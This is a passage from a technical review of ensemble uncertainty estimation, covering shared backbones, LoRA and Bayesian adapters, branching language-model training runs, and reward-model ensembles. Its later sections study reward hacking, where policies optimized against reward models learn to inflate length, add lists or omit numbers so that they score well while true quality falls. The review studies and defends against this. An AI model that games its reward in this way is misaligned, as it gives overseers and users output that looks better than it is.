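BatchEnsemble failed and the other two methods succeeded against different baselines. Zamyatin and colleagues used deep ensembles in the original sense, whose members started from separate random weights. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, all 16 fully fine-tuned networks started from the same pretrained backbone, and the deep ensembles of Turkoglu and colleagues appear to have done so too. Ensembles that started from one checkpoint lost about half the benefit of ensembling on CIFAR-100 in the ResNet-50 experiments, so beating them does not show that a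 shared backbone can replace separately pretrained networks.

In *ST-LoRA*, Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) used a baseline whose members had even more in common, because they were all full networks saved during a single training run. They compared it with LoRA weights, also saved at several points in one run, for a model that outlines cauliflowers and sweet peppers in photographs, and reported that the LoRA results were competitive.

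Results for BatchEnsemble itself are broadly consistent across the studies. In *LoRA-Ensemble*, it was the least accurate ensemble on CIFAR-100, at 68.8%. Turkoglu and colleagues found that it outperformed a single fully fine-tuned network on flowers and textures, but its ECE was 48.7% after a short training run on pet breeds. The poor results therefore do not come only from training small networks from scratch.

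Studies disagree about how well LoRA-Ensemble is calibrated. Suteu and Şerban reran it with four members from one public vision transformer, using the same training recipe for every method. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 7.9%, compared with 2.9% for four fully fine-tuned copies and 4.2% for one network. On ImageNet, its ECE averaged 6.1%, with a standard deviation of 9.2 points across runs. The other two studies found the opposite. The three studies used different backbones and training settings, and calibration appears to be sensitive to both. Underconfidence may also contribute, as it did in the original CIFAR-100 results, where rescaling the confidences after training nearly removed the error.

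LoRA-Ensemble was nevertheless the best of these methods at detecting images very unlike the training data. Its AUROC was 85.7% with CIFAR-100 as the training data and 91.8% with ImageNet, compared with 81.6% and 90.2% for the fully fine-tuned copies. Suteu and Şerban suggest that detection improves as a method moves its members further from the pretrained solution.

Their own method moves the members very little. It gives each one its own scaling factors in the normalization layers, plus a penalty that encourages members to rely on different features. They explain its limits by dividing the epistemic uncertainty of an ideal ensemble in two. Let θ be the backbone and φ a member's scaling factors. Then

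I(Y; θ, φ | x) = I(Y; θ | x) + I(Y; φ | x, θ)

where I(Y; θ, φ | x) is the mutual information between the label Y and all the weights, for an input x. The term I(Y; θ | x) is what one would learn about the label by finding out which backbone to trust. An ensemble with one fixed backbone can't express it. The members can disagree only about how much to rely on each feature, and if the backbone has no feature that sets an unfamiliar object apart, reweighting will not supply one.

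This led Suteu and Şerban to expect good calibration on corrupted images, which the backbone can still represent, and weak detection of unfamiliar ones. On the pretrained transformers, ECE stayed nearly flat as corruption increased, and the method had the lowest ECE on clean images, 1.5% for CIFAR-100 and 1.1% for ImageNet. Its AUROC for detecting the most unfamiliar images was 80.3% with CIFAR-100, no better than one network. The explanation fits these results, but all the ensembles in the comparison came from one checkpoint. A proper test would need several separately pretrained backbones to measure the missing term.

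## Language models that share part of their training

To measure what an ensemble loses by sharing a backbone, researchers need several backbones that differ only in their random seed. Pretraining a large language model several times is expensive, but a few groups have done it and released the models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared how much these models disagree about the same text. They also trained pairs of small language models that shared the first part of a training run and then continued separately.

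### Visible and invisible uncertainty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the tokens that actually follow. Even a perfect model would have some loss, because text is not fully predictable. This minimum, the irreducible loss E, corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. Anything above it is reducible loss, which more data or a better model could remove. If p is the true distribution of the next token and q is the model's prediction,

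loss = E + average KL(p‖q)

As Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide it, the members' average reducible loss consists of a visible part, the spread, and an invisible part, which remains after pooling:

average member loss − E = spread + (loss of the pooled prediction − E)

Calculating the spread requires only the predictions, but finding the invisible part requires an estimate of E. Suppose tokens A and B are equally likely to come next, so the correct probability for A is 0.5.

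| Two members' probabilities for A | Average reducible loss | Visible (spread) | Invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.511 | 0.511 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.255 | 0.112 | 0.144 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |

Both members in the bottom row are badly overconfident in the same way, so their spread is zero. It would also be zero if the true probability of A were 0.9, and both members would then be correct. We cannot tell these two cases apart from the spread, however many members share the error.

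Limited capacity is a likely source of shared error. A small model cannot represent every fact and pattern in its training data, and retraining it from another seed does not add capacity. Exact Bayesian averaging would also miss this error, because the posterior covers only the weight settings of one architecture, and mutual information misses it too. The other term in the decomposition of total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members' predictions, usually counts as aleatoric uncertainty, but it also includes any uncertainty that all the members share because they are too small.

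Reducible loss can be equated with epistemic uncertainty only if the models are calibrated, since otherwise some of the loss is calibration error. The researchers checked this by adjusting the predictions of 45 public models without using the preceding text. The adjustments lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. A more flexible adjustment might lower it further, but the pretrained models seem close to calibrated.

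### Disagreement in larger models

The comparison covers four public families of models and one the researchers trained themselves. Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi each include several training runs that differ only in the random seed. The Qwen ensembles pair models of similar size from two generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, so their members also differ in training data and procedure. The researchers' own models predict text one byte (roughly one character) at a time, which keeps them small enough to train repeatedly.

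The test text came from web pages collected in August 2026, to reduce overlap with the training data. In every family, the spread fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters N:

spread ∝ N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20

| Ensemble | Parameters per member | Members | Exponent for spread | Exponent for invisible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14–405 million | 6–10 | 0.200 | 0.285 |
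| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 7 million–1.3 billion | 3 | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million–1.3 billion | 3 | 0.152 | 0.256 |
| Delphi | 447 million–9.7 billion | 3 | 0.200 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5 paired with Qwen3 | 0.5–15 billion | 2 | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Character-level models | 0.9–170 million | 2–3 | 0.082 | 0.170 |

C4 and Dolma are large text collections. The fits in the table exclude the smallest Pythia and DataDecide models. Including Pythia's lowers the Pythia spread exponent to 0.138.

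Making the Qwen models ten times larger reduces their spread by about 24% and their invisible loss by about 47%. Larger models therefore disagree less, as wider vision models do, but their disagreement accounts for a larger share of their reducible loss. For Delphi, this share rises from 9.3% at 447 million parameters to 14.4% at 9.7 billion. Across the ensembles trained from separate seeds, it ranges from about 5% to 15%, so about 85% or more of the reducible loss does not appear as disagreement.

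These percentages depend on the irreducible loss, which nobody can observe. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it at 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range of 0.260 to 0.334, by fitting curves to the losses of many models. The upper end is the lowest loss any tested model reached, since the irreducible loss cannot be higher. The table applies different assumptions to the same Delphi measurements.

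| Assumed irreducible loss (nats per byte) | Visible share, 447 million parameters | Visible share, 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

The visible share grows with model size for all plausible values of the irreducible loss, although only slightly at the lowest ones. It would shrink with size if the irreducible loss were zero, meaning that text was perfectly predictable. The trend reverses at 0.14 to 0.20 nats per byte, depending on the public model family, which is below the plausible range. The exponents for the spread do not depend on the estimate of irreducible loss.

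Extrapolations are much less certain. For Qwen models with a trillion parameters, the fitted curves give a visible share of 33%, but varying only the irreducible loss within its plausible range gives shares from 17% to 42%. A power law for the total reducible loss also fits the data about as well as one for the invisible part, and the two would give different predictions at larger sizes.

A small visible share can still be useful if disagreement is higher where the error is larger. To test this, the researchers chose a stronger model for each family to stand in for the truth and measured how far the members' predictions were from it in each context. In the largest public models, disagreement explained 27% to 54% of the variation in this error, while the entropy of a single model explained 10% to 27%. For the character-level models, entropy was the better predictor at every size. The stand-in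 for Qwen was a larger Qwen model, so this test would also miss errors common to the whole family.

Pooling also helps more when the spread is larger. Two DataDecide models with 371 million parameters each had a pooled loss of 0.5594 nats per byte, compared with 0.5650 for one model of twice the size trained on the same data. A single model of 598 million parameters, trained on more data with about the same total compute as the pair, matched the pair's loss almost exactly. In most of the other comparisons on ordinary web text, one larger model was better than an ensemble.

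### Branching from a shared run

Separate pretraining runs multiply the cost, so it is tempting to train one network part of the way and then split it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with character-level models:

1. Train a parent network on b bytes of text per parameter.
2. Copy its weights and optimizer state.
3. Let the parent and the copy continue on the same remaining text, in different orders, until each has trained on T = 200 bytes per parameter.
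4. Divide the pair's spread by that of two networks with separate starts and separate data orders.

All the weights keep training after the split. With b set to 1, 5, 25 or 125, the share of spread lost followed

share lost ≈ 0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

The loss of diversity grows roughly as the square root of the shared training, so it is steepest when the networks share little. The saving in computing grows only in proportion to the shared training. Two networks that share a fraction b/T of their training need a fraction b/(2T) less computing in total than two trained separately.

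| Share of training in common | Computing saved for a pair | Spread lost, from the law | Spread lost, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 8% | 5–10% |
| 2.5% | 1.25% | 17% | 12–17% |
| 12.5% | 6.25% | 34% | 30–34% |
| 50% | 25% | 63% | – |
| 62.5% | 31.25% | 70% | 62–75% |
| 90% | 45% | 82% | – |

The measured ranges cover five model sizes and come from held-out educational web pages, and the law comes from the 2026 text. Branching halfway saves a quarter of the computing and loses about 63% of the spread. The 82% figure for branching with a tenth of the training left is an extrapolation, because the latest measured branch was 62.5% of the way through training.

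Networks that split after 0.5% of training also share their initial weights, yet they kept at least 90% of the spread at all five sizes. Evidently, different data orders are almost enough to separate two networks if they take effect early. So are different initial weights, since adding different data orders raised the spread by only about 4%. The loss of diversity comes from the training the networks share. The correlations between their final weights follow the same pattern, at 0.37 to 0.58 for the earliest branch and 0.94 to 0.97 for the latest.

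The evidence for the law is fairly thin. Each size had only one parent and one independent pair for comparison, and the fit leaves out the smallest models, whose earliest branch had slightly more spread than the independent pair. The formula must also fail at the end of training, where it gives a loss of 86% even though two identical networks have no spread. The share of the spread kept by the latest branches rose with model size, from 25% to 38% across the five sizes, so late branching might lose somewhat less spread at the scale of commercial models.

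Fine-tuned copies of a model share nearly all of their training, but fine-tuning switches to new data and a new task. The branching experiment kept the same kind of text throughout, so the law does not directly predict how diverse fine-tuned copies will be. The law does suggest that methods such as SWAG, which collect samples near the end of one run, miss most of the disagreement between separate runs.

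### LoRA ensembles

For language models, memory is another reason to share weights. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-13b, which takes up 25 gigabytes. Each set of LoRA weights, called an adapter, takes up only about 30 megabytes, so many ensemble members can share one frozen copy of the model. They trained five adapters on each of six multiple-choice datasets and reported that ensembling them consistently improved accuracy and calibration over a single adapter.

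They also warned that starting every member from the same pretrained weights removes an important source of randomness and may reduce diversity. On a dataset of commonsense questions, shuffling the training data contributed more to the ensemble's performance than giving the adapters different random starts. Strong penalties for departing from the pretrained model's predictions, or stopping training very early, could eliminate the benefit of ensembling.

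The ensemble was still severely overconfident. After 20 epochs of training on only 411 questions about science, technology and mathematics, the five adapters together answered 41% of questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.40 and an NLL of 4.04. Assigning equal probability to all four answers would give an NLL of 1.39. The averaged prediction can only be that bad if the members often agree on wrong answers with high confidence. A very strong penalty on one of the two adapter matrices kept the NLL from rising, and combining this penalty with ensembling gave the best results.

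The methods also detected unfamiliar questions poorly. In some tests, the confidence of the averaged prediction gave an AUROC of about 0.5 or below for every method. Wang and colleagues suspected that this was because the models had learned to answer these questions. That is plausible, since accuracy on the unfamiliar questions rose during fine-tuning, and a model should have little uncertainty about a question that it can answer.

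None of these experiments included separately pretrained models, so they could not measure what the adapters lost by sharing a pretrained model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured this loss with their character-level models. They froze each parent after training it on 125 bytes of text per parameter, trained two adapters on the remaining text, and compared the pair's spread with that of two independent networks. The rank, which limits how many directions an adapter can change in each layer, was 8, one eighth of the layer width, or half the layer width.

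| Layer width | Full-weight branches | LoRA, rank 8 | LoRA, width/8 | LoRA, width/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 24.7% | 10.8% | 10.0% | 9.0% |
| 256 | 28.4% | 11.8% | 11.9% | 11.2% |
| 384 | 30.7% | 10.5% | 11.5% | 12.3% |
| 512 | 31.8% | 10.0% | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| 768 | 38.3% | 10.2% | 14.4% | 17.9% |

All figures are percentages of the spread of an independent pair. Sharing 62.5% of the training removed most of the diversity, and restricting the remaining updates to adapters reduced it by another factor of two to four. Raising the adapter rank lowered each member's loss at every width but increased the spread only in the three widest models. Even at the highest rank, the adapter branches had less than half the spread of the full-weight branches.

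Although the adapters had less spread, their pooled prediction had a higher loss than a single network that continued training with all its weights. The adapters used a different optimizer setup from the full-weight branches, so the low rank may not explain the whole difference. LoRA is designed to adapt a finished model to a task, so using it to continue pretraining probably put the adapters at a disadvantage.

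These findings, like the image results from LoRA-Ensemble, are compatible with the view that adapters improve on a single fine-tuned model with few extra resources but are a poor substitute for separate pretraining.

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested whether disagreement between adapters identifies wrong answers. They trained five adapters from different random seeds and had each write one answer to every question. They then grouped answers with the same meaning and used the entropy of the groups as the uncertainty score. For comparison, they computed the same score for answers from one model, obtained either by rephrasing the question or by sampling repeatedly. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

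| Model | Five adapters | Five rephrasings | Five random samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.499 | 0.705 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 0.498 | 0.761 | 0.636 |

Disagreement between the adapters was little or no help in detecting the models' errors, although the other scores could detect them. On grade-school mathematics problems, its AUROC was 0.598 for Llama and 0.500 for Gemma. If the adapters nearly always gave the same answer, most disagreement scores would be tied and the AUROC would be close to 0.5. Each adapter also wrote only its most likely answer, which discarded any differences in the probabilities. Averaging the full probabilities might have revealed more.

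### Distributions around one adapter

Bayesian adapter methods train only one adapter, so their samples share more training than the members of a LoRA ensemble do. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to get these samples. One method fits a Laplace approximation to the finished adapter. BLoB learns the mean and variance of a Gaussian over adapter weights during fine-tuning, while TFB adds Gaussian noise to an adapter after training. C-LoRA makes the uncertainty depend on the input.

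Their own method, DALorRA, samples which parts of the adapter to use. An adapter of rank r is a sum of r simple components, and DALorRA switches each one on or off at random:

ΔW = z₁b₁a₁ + z₂b₂a₂ + … + zᵣbᵣaᵣ, where each zⱼ is 0 or 1

Here bⱼ is a column of trained weights and aⱼ is a row of trained weights. Training also sets the probability that each component is on. The method predicts by drawing ten sets of switches and averaging the results. The paper reports excellent calibration without a loss of accuracy.

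All the samples draw on the same trained components and the same frozen model. With a rank of 8, a layer has 256 possible combinations of switches, but none contains a component that a separate training run might have learned. Such a method can correct overconfidence from fine-tuning, because it stops the model from relying on one exact set of weights. It can't capture the variation between pretraining runs, which is why Ravanbakhsh and colleagues list Bayesian adapters alongside LoRA ensembles as limited by their shared backbone.

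### Making the members disagree

If sharing weights reduces disagreement, training could reward it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with the late branches of their character-level models. The parent trained as usual, while the copy minimized

its own loss − 2λ × spread between the two networks

where λ sets the strength of the reward. At λ = 1, this amounts to training the copy to minimize the loss of the pooled prediction. The table shows the results for a network with 2.8 million parameters, in bits per byte.

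| Pair | Average member loss | Spread | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late branches, no reward | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| λ = 0.25 | 1.5432 | 0.0089 | 1.5342 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| λ = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent networks | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

At λ = 1, the spread was 2.7 times as large, but the members became so much worse that the pooled loss hardly changed. Across four model sizes, the reward multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7, and the members' higher loss offset 93% to 106% of the gain. When the researchers averaged probabilities instead of log probabilities, the ensemble got slightly worse at every size. Independent networks had more spread without being less accurate individually.

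The reward mostly added errors that the members did not share (visible loss) and left the shared errors (invisible loss) in place. A user who saw the greater disagreement would therefore have learned little about the original pair's shared mistakes. The experiment measured loss on familiar text, so forced disagreement might still help flag unfamiliar inputs.

Another approach varies the training itself. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) builds ensembles from five adapters that differ in rank, learning rate, random seed, training sample and the layers they modify. It describes the result as a set of alternative fine-tuning decisions that the data give no basis for choosing between. Disagreement in such an ensemble also reflects differences in quality between the training setups, so it is not directly comparable with disagreement between members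 that differ only in seed. *Soft Specialists* (2026) instead trains the adapters together, so that different members can learn conflicting preferences in the training data rather than one model learning a compromise.

Joint training can also cause collapse. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, used five adapters on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to search for solutions to open mathematical problems. A program scored each attempt, and the training gave extra credit to attempts on which the adapters disagreed, to encourage exploration. All five adapters learned from the same attempts and scores. Within two to three epochs, the adapters aligned so closely that the extra credit vanished.

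Riaz and colleagues prevented this collapse with a term that pushes the adapters to respond to different directions in each layer's input. The term stacks the matrices that the adapters apply to their input and rewards a large sum of singular values, which is greatest when the matrices have no direction in common. On a problem about packing circles into a square, average mutual information after the last epoch was 0.022 with the term and 0.0000066 without it. The best solution improved only from 2.6302 to 2.6359, and each result comes from a single run, so the collapse is much clearer than the benefit of preventing it.

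In *POETS* (2026), Menet, Krause and Rahimi kept ensemble members different from one another by giving them different data. The 16 members share almost the entire language model, including weights that are still being trained, and each has only its own LoRA adapter on the final layer. The members train by reinforcement learning on answers that the ensemble generates. Each answer gets a separate random weight for each member, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so a given member skips about 37% of the answers and counts some of the others two or more times.

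This random weighting resembles the resampling that made deep ensembles worse when Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried it. In POETS, however, all members start with identical predictions, and without the weighting they would differ only in the random values inside their adapters. When Menet and colleagues gradually removed the weighting, diversity fell.

The adapters also needed a learning rate 10 to 100 times that of the shared weights. In the best runs, the members' answers became almost completely diverse within the first 5% of training and then slowly converged. Raising the adapter rank from 16 to 256 increased diversity, and ranks of 128 and 256 gave the best results. Rank had a less consistent effect in the character-level experiments, where the adapters modified every block of the network and all trained on the same text. Using more than eight members brought little further improvement.

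POETS measures diversity by how reliably one could tell which member wrote a complete answer. Small differences at each token add up over a long answer, so members can score near the maximum on this measure while making similar predictions for any one token. A test on designing drug-like molecules gives more direct evidence. Menet and colleagues compared the members' disagreement about how good each molecule was with the ensemble's actual squared error, and found a correlation of 0.47 to 0.50. Because individual errors are random, even a perfectly calibrated Gaussian estimate could not exceed a correlation of 0.577.

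Disagreement therefore helped predict which molecules the ensemble would misjudge, even though its members shared nearly all their weights. But correlation, like AUROC, does not depend on scale, so the test shows that disagreement ranks errors well, not that it is large enough.

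## Reward models that share their pretraining

An error shared by every member of an ensemble does more harm when optimization can exploit it. This can happen with reward models, which score a language model's responses so that developers can select or train for better ones. A developer usually builds a reward model by taking a pretrained language model, replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number, and fine-tuning it on pairs of responses that people have compared. Reward models for the same task therefore often start from the same pretrained weights.

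Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. Training usually assumes that

P(people prefer y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

and minimizes the negative log-likelihood of people's choices. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Two ensemble members could then agree on every comparison while their scores differed by 5, which would look like strong disagreement. To prevent this, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, added a small penalty on (r(x, y₁) + r(x, y₂))², which keeps the scores centred near zero.

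### How optimization exploits errors

Best-of-n selection draws n responses from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model, called the policy, to maximize

average score − λ × KL(policy‖initial policy)

A smaller λ lets the policy move further from where it started.

Both methods favor responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose 64 responses are equally good and their scores differ only because of independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation s. The highest score then overstates the quality of its response by about 2.3s on average, or about 3.9s with 12,500 responses.

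In reinforcement learning, the ideal solution multiplies the initial probability of each response by exp(r(x, y)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Overrating a response by 1 point therefore multiplies its probability relative to the others by 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and by about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the loss of true reward grows exponentially with the size of the errors and with 1/λ. When the score keeps rising while true quality falls, researchers call this overoptimization or reward hacking.

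Averaging several reward models leaves smaller errors to exploit if the models err differently. Suppose each model's errors have standard deviation s, and the highest-scoring of 64 equally good responses is selected. A single model overrates that response by about 2.3s on average. Averaging five models reduces this to about 1.2s if their errors have a correlation of 0.1, but only to about 2.2s if the correlation is 0.9.

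Conservative aggregation rules go further by lowering the score when members disagree. The table applies four rules to invented scores from three reward models.

| Response | True quality | Members' scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Off-topic | 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 | −0.55 |
| Padded | 0 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

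Of the four rules, only the mean ranks the off-topic response above the sound one. All four wrongly select the padded response when it is available. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that no calculation from the scores alone can identify this kind of error, because the scores would be the same if the padded response really deserved a 2.

### A first warning

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found early signs that reward models fine-tuned from the same language model are too similar. Each member of their ensemble started as a copy of one pretrained model with a new random final layer. They fine-tuned all the weights of each member on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. To add variety, they randomly chose, for each member, whether to count each comparison twice or not at all.

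The averaged predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement between members was of little use. Collecting human labels for the comparisons with the most disagreement improved accuracy no more than choosing comparisons at random. In a second test, a reward model trained on all the data supplied the labels, so Gleave and Irving knew the correct probabilities. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. They suspected that the shared pretrained model was the cause, but they did not compare their ensembles with ones whose members were pretrained separately.

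### Twenty-five reward models

To make that comparison, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a language model architecture, five times from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The random seed determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

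The reward models scored summaries of Reddit posts, replies from a digital assistant, and the factual consistency of news summaries. On held-out data like the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, and the standard deviation of their accuracy never exceeded 1.2 points on any task. For Reddit summaries, average accuracy rose from 65.8% at the smallest model size to 71.4% at the largest.

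The reward models' scores diverged once the researchers optimized against one of them. The table shows the average score that this model gave its top-ranked response, alongside the average scores that models with the same pretraining seed and models with different seeds gave that response. For a single random response, all three averages are equal.

| Task and parameters | Ranking model | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seed |
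|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64, 220 million | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| Summaries, best of 64, 770 million | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| Summaries, best of 64, 3 billion | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| Replies, best of 32, 220 million | 2.27 | 2.14 | 1.91 |
| Replies, best of 32, 770 million | 2.29 | 2.13 | 1.96 |
| Replies, best of 32, 3 billion | 2.29 | 2.10 | 1.96 |

In every row, the ranking model overrated its choice compared with the scores from models with other pretraining seeds. Models with the same pretraining seed repeated 41% to 73% of that overrating. The gap between same-seed and different-seed scores persisted with scale, although it narrowed from 0.23 to 0.13 for assistant replies. These figures also understate the problem, because they would not include an error common to all 25 models.

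At the largest size, two reward models picked the same summary out of 16 in 57% of cases if they shared a pretraining seed and in 40% if they did not. Reinforcement learning against one model reduced agreement further, especially when λ was small.

### Ensembles from separate pretraining runs

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed. The table gives the share of prompts on which a larger T5 reward model scored the selected response above one from the initial policy. The ensembles in the table use the mean of their members' scores.

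| Task and parameters | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best of 64, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, best of 64, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Summaries, best of 64, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Replies, best of 32, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Replies, best of 32, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
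| Replies, best of 32, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining seed roughly doubled the benefit of ensembling for summaries and helped less for replies. The aggregation rule mattered less than the source of diversity. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation, and the mean was usually the best or close to it. With the smallest models, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean raised the pretraining ensemble's result on summaries from 72.1% to 73.1%.

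Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n selection did. The next table gives the larger reward model's average score for Reddit summaries, again using the mean for the ensembles.

| Parameters and λ | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million, λ = 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| 220 million, λ = 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
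| 770 million, λ = 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| 770 million, λ = 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion, λ = 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| 3 billion, λ = 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Weakening the penalty should improve the policy if the reward is sound. With the smallest reward models, it made every policy worse, although the decline was smaller with the pretraining ensemble. At the middle size, only the pretraining ensemble still gained from the weaker penalty. At the largest size, the two kinds of ensemble scored about the same, and both did much better than a single reward model.

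The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller models, so it may share their mistakes. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model with no access to that data, to compare responses. Its comparisons also favored the ensembles over single models. For best-of-n selection, the advantage of separate pretraining was statistically significant for summaries but not for assistant replies. PaLM 2's comparisons also showed more overoptimization in reinforcement learning than the larger T5 model's scores had, which suggests that the T5 scores are somewhat too high.

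### Errors that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five ways in which training distorted the responses even when the reward came from five separately pretrained models:

- About half of the assistant's replies came to contain lists, compared with about 8% of the replies in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that Reddit summaries copied from the post also doubled.
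- News summaries became much shorter.
- News summaries also left out numbers.

The preference data are a plausible cause of the longer summaries and the copying. The summaries people chose were slightly longer and slightly closer to the original wording than the ones they rejected. A model can fit those choices by learning that longer is better, and the data don't show where this stops being true. All five members trained on the same comparisons, so changing the pretraining seed does not remove the pattern. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data, which is where reinforcement learning takes the policy.

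The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were equally common in preferred and rejected replies. The members may have learned to reward some other feature that lists tend to have, or the preference may come from their shared pretraining text.

The reward for the news summaries measured only consistency with the article, and a short summary without numbers contains less that could be wrong. The reward models may therefore have scored such summaries correctly. If so, the reward itself was incomplete, and even a perfectly diverse ensemble would give these summaries high scores. Ensembling brought only small gains on this task, and separate pretraining made little difference.

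### Why a synthetic test gave better results

Coste, Anwar and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of responses, then trained much smaller reward models on the labels. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people. The five members of each ensemble shared their pretraining and differed only in the initial values of the final layer and the order of the data.

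Besides the mean, they tested the minimum of the members' scores and a rule that subtracts a multiple of the members' variance from the mean. Neither of these conservative rules led to overoptimization in best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final result over single reward models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

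In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules alone reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made the policy considerably worse.

| Design | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels | From a larger reward model | From people |
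| Differences between members | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning seed, or pretraining seed as well |
| Parameters per reward model | 7 million to 1.3 billion | 220 million to 3 billion |
| Most responses per prompt in best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 |
| Final judge | The model that supplied the labels | A larger reward model, PaLM 2, and counts of features such as length |

The choice of labels and judge probably explains most of the difference. In the synthetic test, the large reward model is right by definition, so if it gives high scores to long replies full of lists, a policy that produces them counts as successful. Randomly reversed labels have no consistent direction, so ensemble members are likely to fit them differently and disagree. The test therefore contains many errors that an ensemble can remove and few of the systematic errors that people's choices can introduce.

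Eisenstein and colleagues also note that they trained a separate policy roughly to convergence for each value of λ, while Coste and colleagues measured the reward over a single training run as the policy moved away from its starting point. A policy partway through a run may not yet have found the highest-scoring responses at that distance from the start.

In both studies, ensembles usually beat a single reward model. The results differ on whether conservative rules beat the mean, but Coste and colleagues used smaller models and searched through far more responses, so one member's extreme score was more likely to determine the outcome. That fits the slight advantage conservative rules had among the smallest T5 models.

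In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) repeated the synthetic approach with even less diverse members. They put three output layers on one shared network and used the lowest of the three scores. This worked about as well as three separate reward models, which suggests that ensembles do not need much diversity to do well in such synthetic tests.

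### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Later work supports the conclusion that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. The recent studies described here did not pretrain their own models from several seeds, so the evidence that varying the pretraining seed helps still comes from the T5 experiments.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports the most direct recent test. Five automated judges were used to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school math problems with checkable answers. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37% of the problems. Choosing by the judges' mean score selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge. Using the minimum score, a disagreement penalty, or weights based on the judges' error correlations each reached 10.8%, a difference from the mean well within the margin of error. The ensemble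 selected correct answers slightly more often than the average single judge, and its score overstated quality by clearly less.

In another experiment, the paper estimated that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because the experiment used another learned judge as its standard of quality, and the paper proves that random error in the standard looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges.

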